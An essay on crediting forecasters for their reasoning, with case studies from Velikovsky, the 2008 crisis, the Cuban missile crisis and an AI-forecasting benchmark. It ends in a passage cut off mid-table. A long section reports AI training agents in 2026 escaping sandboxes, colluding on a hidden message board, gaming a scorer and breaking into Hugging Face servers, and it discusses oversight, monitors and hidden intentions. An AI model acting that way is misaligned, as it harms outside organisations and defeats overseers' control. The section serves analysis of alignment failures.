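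These forecasts were risky and well documented, but the reasons for them were wrong. Velikovsky expected Venus to be hot inside because he believed it had only recently come out of Jupiter, according to a letter defending him in Physics Today. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Philip Morrison attributed the heat to a greenhouse effect. The letter cites a 1980 article to dispute this, on the grounds that carbon dioxide could account for only part of the heat. Planetary scientists now agree that the thick carbon dioxide atmosphere keeps the surface hot.

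Even before anyone knew why Venus was hot, Velikovsky's correct prediction could not make his theory probable. Suppose a hot Venus was certain if he was right and had a 5% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 20, which would make a plausible hypothesis much more probable. But a planet that leaves Jupiter and settles into a nearly circular orbit within a few thousand years conflicts with a great deal of established physics. If the theory's prior probability was one in a million, the correct prediction raises it to about one in 50,000.

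Bargmann and Motz asked scientists to credit Velikovsky with the two predictions and to re-examine his other conclusions objectively. The first request was fair, and the second makes sense for conclusions that are easy to test. In June 1954 Velikovsky had asked Albert Einstein to help get Jupiter surveyed for radio emission, and astronomers could have done that without accepting his theory about comets. His next prediction might justify an evening of observation with a radio telescope, but it would not justify a policy that depended on his theory being true, especially since Bargmann and Motz listed only his successes, which don't show how often he was wrong.

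### The wrong crisis

The economist Alan Taylor notes that before 2008, many prominent economists and policymakers worried about countries that bought much more abroad than they sold, above all the United States. Foreigners, including Asian governments, were lending America the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dollar Crisis*, foreign investors did not seem to expect a large fall in the dollar, so if one began, they might realise their mistake and all try to sell at once. The dollar would then plunge and American interest rates would rise.

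A severe financial crisis did come in 2008, but its cause was not the one these economists had predicted. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, the historian Adam Tooze says that the crisis they predicted did not happen and that their warnings distracted from the real one. In a Committee on Global Thought version of the same text, he says that China did not sell and that panicking investors wanted the safety of US government bonds. *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis*, Prospect's review of Tooze's book, describes how lending between banks collapsed instead.

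The dollar pessimists were right if the forecast event was "a severe financial crisis in America", but wrong if it was "a collapse of the dollar". Their account of how the crisis would unfold could count against them more than a simple miss, because a forecast that investors will flee American government debt gives a low probability to investors rushing into it, which is what happened.

The mistake also affected what they thought was safe. Brad Setser, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that many economists took strong foreign demand for American corporate bonds, including mortgage-backed ones, as a sign that risk was moving away from the centre of American finance. Much of that demand actually came from investment vehicles set up by American institutions and from European banks that had borrowed heavily in dollars. A regulator who watched only for sales by Asian governments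 could have found it reassuring.

The pessimists arguably still deserve partial credit. In *Global Imbalances and the Financial Crisis*, Obstfeld and Rogoff argue that the trade imbalances and the banking crisis had common causes. Easy foreign borrowing let the United States postpone difficult choices, and foreign banks helped finance its deficit by buying assets that later proved toxic. If they are right, the pessimists had noticed a real weakness but were wrong about where it would do damage. Setser also thinks that America's foreign financing before autumn 2008 was shakier than later commentary suggested. In a VoxEU survey of the dispute, some economists consider the imbalances a minor factor, while one considers them the leading cause.

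An institution can include this sort of doubt in the calculation. Return to the invented dissenter and suppose that an inquiry names route B, but might be mistaken. Say that it was four times as likely to name B if B was the true cause as if A was. Each view's probability for what the institution has seen is then proportional to its figure for A plus four times its figure for B:

dissenter: 35 + (4 × 5) = 55

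mainstream: 1 + (4 × 4) = 17

The likelihood ratio is 55/17, or about 3.2, which raises the dissenter's weight from 10% to 26%. The weight would be 12% if the cause were certain and 47% if it were unknown.

When a dollar pessimist next warns of an unsustainable build-up of debt, the institution could reasonably look for one, but it should get separate advice on which part of the system will break first. It should also ask whether the pessimist can now explain why the dollar held up, since someone who can't is likely to make the same mistake again.

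### McCone and the missiles

John McCone, the director of the CIA, is often remembered for deducing that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 29 August 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, McCone concluded that such costly defences made sense only if the Soviets meant to hide and protect ballistic missiles, and he sent a series of cables from his honeymoon in France asking for more reconnaissance. The CIA's Board of National Estimates disagreed. On 19 September the official estimate was that Soviet missiles capable of striking the United States were unlikely to appear in Cuba, but a U-2 photographed them there on 14 October.

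The air defences were weaker evidence of ballistic missiles than McCone thought. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) notes that the Soviets had already sent the same surface-to-air missile to other client states. As an invented example, suppose the prior probability of ballistic missiles was 10%, and the Soviets were 90% likely to install such defences if ballistic missiles were coming and 10% likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the probability rises to 50%. But if the Soviets often gave these defences to friendly governments, they might have been 60% likely to install them even with no ballistic missiles coming. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to 14%.

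McCone was also wrong about the order of events. On 10 September he suggested that the ballistic missiles would arrive once the defences had secured Cuba from overflights. Holland reports that recognisable missile equipment reached western Cuba about a week later. On 4 October McCone still thought the air defences were almost certainly not working.

But the air defences were not McCone's only reason, or his first. His own chronology, *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, shows that he raised the possibility of ballistic missiles on 10 August, before anyone had identified the equipment arriving in Cuba. Later that month, according to Holland, he argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew he was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. Drawing on later historical work, Smith (2007) says in *The Perils of Analysis* that Khrushchev did see the missiles' strategic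 value, as McCone believed, but that this seems to have been secondary to his fear of losing Cuba to an American invasion.

McCone made a better argument in his last cable, on 20 September, when he wrote that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets such a strong bargaining position that they might take unexpected risks to get one. The official estimate went wrong on this point because the analysts who wrote it thought the risk was out of character. McCone was therefore partly right for the right reasons, and it would be unfair to call his success a lucky guess about air defences. He also claimed less at the time than legend suggests. In a cable of 16 September, published as the State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), he said he did not wish to be "overly alarming" and asked the CIA to keep the government informed of the danger of a surprise.

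The people who overruled him had respectable reasons too. Kent (1964), who headed the board, defends its estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He says that no evidence of the missiles had reached the board by 19 September and that the Soviets had behaved cautiously in earlier crises. Analysts had also learned to distrust eyewitnesses. CIA's *Two Witnesses for Defense* counts more than 200 reports of Soviet missiles in Cuba before January 1962, months before any strategic missiles arrived.

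Kent's weakest argument is that Khrushchev's retreat vindicated the board because the board had correctly judged how strongly America would react. The board's job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, and its mistaken prediction depended on the assumption that he understood the likely American reaction as well as the board did. Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested that assumption.

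Smith also quotes a scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's dissent. That is a fair reason not to defer to McCone on everything. Holland describes him as a militant anti-communist whom one senior official considered too suspicious, and who in August proposed staging a fake attack on an American base as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Someone like that might suspect the worst of any Soviet shipment, so his arguments deserve more attention than his suspicions. The next time he infers a hidden purpose from something visible, his colleagues should find out how often the same thing appears for innocent reasons. They should also ask him what risks his opponent might consider worth taking, because he had judged this better than they had.

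### Scoring AI forecasters on their reasons

Historians took decades to make these judgments, and an institution with many forecasts to assess will want a faster method. In *WORLDREASONER* (June 2026), Chi, Chamoun and colleagues try to automate the comparison for forecasts made by AI systems. They score each forecast separately on its outcome, evidence and reasoning.

The researchers assembled 345 questions whose answers were already known, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 from news stories. They gave an AI agent a question and a pretend date in the past, and blocked any article published on or after that date. The agent returned an answer, a probability and its sources. In some versions of the test, it also drew a causal graph, a diagram of dated events and how each leads to the next.

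To judge the reasoning, other AI agents read what was published up to the day the question was settled and draw their own graph of how the outcome came about. They rate each event for its impact on the outcome and for their confidence in that rating, and multiply the two. The five events with the highest products are the key events. An event in the forecaster's graph matches a key event if the descriptions are similar enough and the dates are no more than seven days apart. Then:

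key-event recall = number of key events matched ÷ 5

An agent gets a score of 20% if it finds one of the five. The researchers average the scores over all questions. They measure evidence in a similar way with source precision, the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the collection gathered afterwards.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on a sample of 120 questions. They left out any question that had opened before a model's training data ended, because the model might simply remember the answer. This precaution made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Working from memory alone, it answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly but only 52.7% of those that remained. Some of its apparent skill at forecasting was probably recollection. The averages across the six models were:

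| What the agent could use | Correct answers | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 58.7% | no graph |
| Memory and a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | no graph |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before the answer was known | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| The live web and a causal graph | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Searching for evidence helped the agents most, but drawing a graph did not make their answers more accurate. The agents in the last row used the live web after the questions had been settled, so they could sometimes look up the answer. They gave far more correct answers than the agents in the row above but found fewer of the key events.

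Accuracy and good reasoning were only loosely related. Among agents that used search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered 10.8% of the key events and incorrect ones 8.0%. The gap in source precision was wider, at 62.6% against 48.0%. Without search, correct and incorrect forecasts recovered nearly the same share of key events, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Knowing only that one of these agents was right would tell you very little about whether it had identified the causes.

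The low scores partly reflect a strict matching rule. When the researchers used a method that recognises paraphrases, recall with search and a graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2%. The reference graphs are a more serious problem. Human reviewers checked 492 of their events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23% for factual errors such as wrong dates, sources that did not support the event and, in 26 cases, events they could not verify. The reviewers did not check every causal link.

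The agents that draw the reference graphs also know the outcome before they decide which events were important. Fischhoff's students, who also knew the outcome, gave more importance to facts that fitted it. Each graph must also contain more than ten events and a causal chain at least three steps long, and if it falls short, the system adds intermediate causes and tries again. This could give a simple accident a complicated history. The researchers compared their graphs with prices on Polymarket, and in 75.3% of 81 questions the events pointed in the same overall direction as the market had moved. This is some evidence that the graphs get the direction right, but the traders and the agents may have read the same news stories.

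A forecaster can therefore score badly for leaving out a cause that seemed important only afterwards, or score well for telling the same plausible story as the person who built the graph. For an important forecast, an institution would do better to have two investigators write separate accounts of the cause without seeing what the dissenter or the mainstream said. Where the accounts differ, the institution can calculate the dissenter's score under each.

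## Early warnings about AI misalignment, checked against the incidents of 2026

People who warned early about AI misalignment made several separate claims, and by late 2026 some had held up much better than others. Most of these claims go back to three texts from 2008 to 2014, when no AI system could hold a sensible conversation.

### What the early texts claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI, even one with a harmless goal, would develop certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win games while it is switched off and can win more of them with extra computing power. Without special precautions, he thought, the robot would resist being shut down, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources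 whatever the danger to people. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they help with almost any goal.

Omohundro added that most such systems would protect their measure of success from tampering. For example, a scoreboard that wrongly shows a win would not help a robot that aims to win at chess.

Yudkowsky worried more about the gap between what programmers intend and what they build. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) discusses a proposal to make an AI kind by training it to treat smiling faces as a sign of human happiness. The training might appear to work, yet a powerful system could still cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Programmers could choose a bad goal, or they could misunderstand their own code and build a system that pursued a goal they didn't choose.

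He also thought that an AI able to improve itself might very quickly become vastly more intelligent. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines keep making themselves smarter. The idea was controversial from the start. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated it online, at book length, with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

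The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine might satisfy the letter of its instructions in a way its makers would hate, and that a clever system might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only when they could no longer stop it. He also thought that going from roughly human ability to far beyond it would probably take somewhere between minutes and a few years, not decades, and that a single project might then get far ahead of all the others.

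None of the three put a date or a probability on these claims, so they were not strictly forecasts. But all three gave their reasons long before the incidents of 2026, so people can compare those reasons with what caused the incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for thousands of companies and researchers. The agents that attacked it came from OpenAI, which explains how this happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

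In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended most of the agents in this training to work alone and without internet access. Some of them got around both restrictions and turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The people leading the response did not know about the board or realise that the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI then resumed its security tests.

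One of these tests, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can attack software. Each task gives the agent a target program and a known weakness, which it must use to obtain a hidden code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents anyway, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

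On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. They could have received full marks by handing in the codes, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

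Some agents looked for clues about the scorer in data held by Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that the site's users had left exposed online, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

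Over the following week, agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. The company connected the two on 20 July.

Anthropic had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, going back to April. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth case.

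### Why the agents attacked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of what agents did, most with small gaps. The records include the *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. When Wijk and colleagues say that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something, they are relying on what it wrote in these notes and what it then did, and the words need not imply that it has an inner life.

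For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the investigators listed every reason that appeared in the notes:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
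| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters less than it seems, because both are ways to pass a test by cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found them hard to tell apart.

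The agents knew that they were going beyond their task. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but in August, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had often written that the attack was out of bounds, and found no case where an agent had concluded that it was allowed. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, and another vetoed this as manipulation. But these scruples rarely stopped the attack. One agent noted that Hugging Face was outside its task, but carried on after noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking.

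OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. A run that helped produce the main research model rewarded agents for cheating by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them, and they did this more and more often. OpenAI had also taught its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks they carried this habit over to tasks it meant them to do alone.

These findings have serious limits. OpenAI agreed the questions and dates with the investigators and could redact non-public information. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, accused OpenAI of setting extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had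 taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The basic sequence of events is fairly secure because it matches OpenAI's account, but the counts of motives are less reliable because nobody had time to check them closely.

### The claims one by one

| Early claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
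|---|---|---|
| Capable systems seek access and resources, whatever their goal | Agents collected credentials and control of computers, sometimes with no clear use for their own task | Supported |
| They protect themselves | Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others | Undecided |
| They protect their measure of success from tampering | Agents worked for days on ways to fool the scorer | Contradicted |
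| People can't fully write down what they want | The agents understood the written instructions, but training had rewarded cheating | Undecided |
| A system will not do what its makers meant | Hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task | Supported, in some conditions |
| Takeoff is fast | AI has sped up AI research by an uncertain amount | Undecided |
| Takeoff is local, with one project far ahead | Several companies have models of similar ability | Contradicted so far |
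| There is little warning | OpenAI had signs from late May, and the break-in did limited damage | Contradicted so far |

The first claim is the warners' strongest. Omohundro predicted 18 years in advance that a capable system given an innocent goal would likely break into other machines. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

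It is harder to establish whether Omohundro was right about the cause. He thought that this behaviour came from goal-seeking itself and would appear in systems of any design. If agents at OpenAI sought access mainly because training had rewarded them for it, a differently trained system might not do so. The two explanations overlap, because training can only reward such behaviour if it helps with the task, but they lead to different expectations about the next system.

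Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would protect themselves held up less well. Agents on the message board recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run, but others persuaded it to. Giving up a run so that a stranger can pass a different task is odd behaviour for the single-minded goal-seeker he described, even if, as his defenders can point out, he saw self-protection as a means to an end and many volunteers already thought they had failed.

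Omohundro also expected systems to protect their measure of success, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents did the reverse by faking passes. Training may well have made a passing score their real goal, so that faking a pass counted as success for them. But that explanation was made after the event, so Omohundro earns no credit for this part of his argument.

The fifth claim's accuracy depends on how strongly it is stated. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board, which is 6% even if the total was as low as 20,000. A claim in 2008 that advanced systems would always ignore their makers' intentions was therefore wrong about most of these agents, although many of them never had an impossible task or never found the board. The weaker claim that a system would sometimes do so was right, but few people would have disagreed with it.

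Supporters and critics disagree about what Yudkowsky forecast about takeoff. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one person recalls a literature in which a single AI improves itself within days or months, before anything comparable exists, and says that deferring to it would have led to bad predictions. Another replies that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was "expressly ambivalent" about speed and mainly asked people to prepare for the fastest plausible case. That describes its advice fairly, but the chapter also called large jumps in intelligence probable. A fast takeoff could still happen. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, which is at least consistent with the beginning of one. But the picture of a lone project with no near rivals fits 2026 badly, and Sacks was right about that in 2025.

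Some of the evidence against "little warning" also reflects badly on OpenAI. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI now calls the break-in a "warning shot". Bostrom's position was more subtle than "little warning" suggests. In one of his scenarios, driverless vehicles crash and a military drone kills civilians, but as the systems improve, people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer. His main fear was a system that hides its intentions from people. In his own summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their concealment was aimed at the automated scorer, so the incident doesn't settle whether Bostrom's fear was justified.

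### The dispute over human values

People had argued at length about the fourth claim well before the break-in. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, many people noticed that it gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what they meant. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this counted against the early case. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

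Barnett began with two ways an assistant can fail to do what you want. Your instructions may not capture what you want, or the assistant may not be motivated to follow them. He said that MIRI had presented both as hard problems for AI, and that language models had made the first much easier.

Barnett relied partly on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for the history. In the essay, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie hurls her out. The man did not specify that she should survive, and a complete wish would have to include many other conditions too. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. He treated choosing the right objective and making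 a machine pursue it as separate tasks, and said both needed work.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an ordinary person. He concluded that people could use it as a rough statement of human values, which MIRI had expected to be hard to produce. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

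Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgments. The complexity of human values matters, he said, because developers have to build all of it into the system's goals, which is harder than building it into its knowledge. He also added a note to the 2007 essay saying that its example is not about AI. Another defender compared a machine that consults GPT-4 about right and wrong with one that phones a stranger for advice, arguing that both can get good advice but nothing makes them follow it. Critics answered that a language model's understanding is part of the system, so developers might be able to direct the system towards it, which they could never do with a stranger on the phone.

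Yudkowsky added his note years later, so it can't establish what the essay claimed in 2007. A better source is MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes in his own notes. Citing Bostrom's book, the agenda says that a system's ability to work out people's goals is not enough, because developers must also deliberately build it to pursue them. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the distinction between knowing people's goals and caring about them is older than the models that made it convenient.

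But the same agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine, and Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". The first claim still holds, since nobody has written those intentions out by hand, but the second now looks too pessimistic. In a later review on the GreaterWrong copy of Barnett's post, one reader recalls that in 2007 people in this circle thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that by then it would be too late. The reader thinks most of them changed their minds as language models improved, then forgot that they had. At least one person at MIRI acknowledged a change, telling Barnett's side that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected such good language skills so early.

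Barnett seems to have the stronger argument about what people used to believe, but his opponents have the stronger one about how much follows from it, because an AI can describe human values accurately and still act against them.

The break-in partly supports both of them. A year after his original post, Barnett repeated that language models do not take instructions with the disastrous literalness of the genie or the broom. OpenAI's agents didn't either. They understood that they should use only the named weakness, and nothing in their notes suggests that a clearer instruction would have helped. But Barnett also said that these models generally act as the user intends, and here hundreds of them did not. The flawed goal came from their training, which had rewarded passing scores however the agents obtained them. That is closer to Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces than to his genie.

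### Who was right about 2026

The case that the early warnings were right in substance rests on two of the claims. Capable agents sought access nobody had given them, and they did so while writing that it was wrong. Neither required superintelligence or a sudden takeoff. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to call the incident a software fault, yet it says that its models were misaligned and that the incident shows a possible loss of control.

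A sceptic can fairly reply that some of the warnings were right only about something too general to deserve much credit. OpenAI illustrates its account with a boat-racing program from about a decade ago, which learned to circle and collect the same targets without ever finishing the race. By then researchers of every opinion knew that AI systems cheat at their tasks, so expecting it earns a warner little credit. Under the route calculation, credit depends on how much the two sides' forecasts differed about what actually happened.

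Views were much further apart on access and resources. In 2018 a writer on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog at Utrecht University discussed Omohundro's argument in a post titled *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, and called an article sympathetic to it misguided. Omohundro's claim was specific enough for an academic to reject, and it did better than the rejection. He deserves real credit for it, and more than people who took only a general fear of AI from him.

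A lot of evidence also supports the engineering explanation. OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it gives its customers, and gave the agents many tasks they could not solve. It did not monitor the agents' chains of thought during these tests. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym.

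All this explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Rewarding agents for cheating is also bad engineering. But if better training removes the behaviour, engineers will have solved a real misalignment problem, and the people who warned about it were still right to do so.

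Other critics had argued that the real danger was unreliable software in the hands of careless companies, and they were largely right about the companies. One team at OpenAI saw the first signs in May, another dealt with the crash in July without understanding those signs, and the company then restarted tests with reduced safeguards. A critic who had predicted poor internal communication and commercial haste, without mentioning misalignment, would have come close to predicting how the incident unfolded.

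"Unreliable" describes only half of what the agents did. They misjudged the scorer and went to great trouble for no benefit. But they found software flaws that the makers didn't know about, divided the work among hundreds of agents and kept going for days. Someone who expected AI to fail mainly through incompetence would not have predicted this.

On present evidence, the best account combines two of these explanations. The early warnings better explain why agents sought access and ignored limits that they understood, while critics of those warnings better explain why nobody stopped the agents. The incidents give little support to the early texts' picture of one system pulling ahead of everyone else, and none of the incidents shows that a more capable AI would set out to harm people.

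### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The inquiry at OpenAI left out the most useful questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It also wants to know whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

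OpenAI could help decide between these explanations by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training rewards cheating, then giving both the same impossible tasks. If the version trained without those rewards stops and reports that the task is broken, that would strongly support the engineers' explanation. If it searches for credentials instead, that would support Omohundro's explanation, and more strongly if other companies got the same result with their own models. OpenAI says it is already training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, so results of this kind may come soon.

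The hundredfold improvement also needs more study. If 1% of runs led to an attack without the ordinary protections and 0.01% did with them, 50,000 runs would produce 500 attacks without them and 5 with them. Five is far better, but one successful attack can be enough. An institution would want to know whether the improvement lasts as models become more capable, and whether agents behave better because they have different aims or because they have noticed that someone is watching. If they behave well only when watched, that would be evidence for Bostrom's fear about hidden intentions, which the break-in left open.

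Comparing companies would help to test whether carelessness caused the incidents. If firms with weak monitoring and poor procedures have most of the incidents, and careful firms have hardly any, then management explains most of the difference. Anthropic's breaches don't settle the question. The company's reputation for caution suggests that the problem goes beyond careless firms, but it had also set up its tests wrongly.

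These comparisons work better if people record their forecasts beforehand. The institution could ask someone who has warned about misalignment, a security engineer and a critic of the AI companies how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, an agent with full safeguards will break into an outside organisation's systems without being told to. It should also ask how they think this would happen. Each would then have given a forecast with a date and an expected cause, which is more than Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom provided.

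## How far one correct warning should raise trust

Suppose the warner, the security engineer and the critic all give forecasts for 2027, and only one of them says an agent is likely to break into an outside organisation. If that happens, that person has earned some extra trust, but less than most people would give. Some forecasters are right once by luck, and others because they always predict disaster.

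In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a severe recession. Many people thought he was a crank, but after the crash heads of state asked for his advice. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later predictions that were wrong. He said in October 2008 that governments would have to close the markets for a week or two, in January 2009 that oil would stay below $40 all year (it ended just under $80), and in March 2009 that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 (it closed the year above 1,115). A journalist picked these three misses, so they don't establish a track record any more than his one correct warning does, but two researchers have studied whether this pattern of one big success followed by misses is common.

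### Why bold forecasters make the famous calls

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, meaning low average accuracy over many forecasts. In their mathematical model, forecasters receive noisy information and differ in how well they use it. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who takes everything into account seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to the latest information predicts them often, and so gets more of them right.

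A small version with invented numbers shows how this works. Sales of new products average 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of products sell between 80 and 120. Before each launch, forecasters see a market test whose result is the true sales figure plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 20. Because the error varies as much as sales do, the best forecast goes only halfway from the average to the test result:

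careful forecast = 100 + ½ × (test result − 100)

overreacting forecast = test result

If the test result is 140, the careful forecaster predicts sales of 120 and the overreactor predicts 140. Only about 2% of products sell as many as 140. For a product that sells 140, the overreactor forecasts 140 or more half the time, whenever the test error is not negative. The careful forecaster does so only if the test result is at least 180, which happens about 2% of the time. The overreactor is therefore more than 20 times as likely to predict the hit.

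Across all products, though, the careful forecaster is typically off by about 14 and the overreactor by 20. When the overreactor forecasts sales of 140 or more, sales reach that level less than one time in five. The careful forecaster rarely predicts a hit, but those predictions come true at least half the time. If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, an employer who hires whoever predicted the last hit will nearly always hire the worse one.

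Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments, where the participants whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) suggests that personality drives people to make such predictions. Participants in an experiment gain no publicity from being bold, so they were probably not just seeking attention.

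The two researchers also studied professional forecasters, using predictions that about 50 economists made for the Wall Street Journal's survey between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted a prediction as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with more correct extreme predictions were less accurate overall. The economist with the most, six, was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

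The economist Sung Won Sohn ranked first in the survey for 2005 after predicting high inflation when most others expected low inflation. He had visited a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people had money to spend. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The survey evidence is limited because it covers only three years and because economists forecast inflation repeatedly, whereas an institution may hear only a handful of warnings about AI. An unsigned post on the blog Daily Speculations criticizes the short period and argues that the measure almost guarantees the result. The post reports a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme calls and average error, where 1 would be a perfect match. The criticism of the measure is partly fair, since anyone who scatters forecasts widely will make both more correct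 extreme calls and larger errors. But bold forecasters become famous in the same way in the model, so the survey is still a useful illustration that this can happen among professionals.

Incentives are a rival explanation for the economists' boldness. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which uses the same newspaper's panel, cites research suggesting that professionals may gain from making more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. Denrell, however, says that the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. An economist who exaggerates for attention might still have good judgment and give a sober forecast in private. An institution could check by asking for a private forecast.

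Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives a better rule, that a success is informative to the extent that able people are *proportionally* more likely to achieve it. Suppose there are equal numbers of able and less able people. If 50% of the able and 5% of the less able succeed, 91% of those who succeed are able. If 95% of the able and 50% of the less able succeed, the gap is still 45 percentage points, but only 66% of those who succeed are able.

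### Past silence

To apply this rule to warnings, an institution needs to consider who else would have given the same warning. Suppose that 10% of forecasters are skilled, and warn in 60% of the years when a disaster follows and 3% of quiet years. Another 10% warn every year. The remaining 80% warn at random in 2% of years. A disaster happens, and the institution looks at who warned of it. Out of 1,000 forecasters:

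| Type | Forecasters | Chance of warning | Correct warnings | Share of correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 60% | 60 | 34% |
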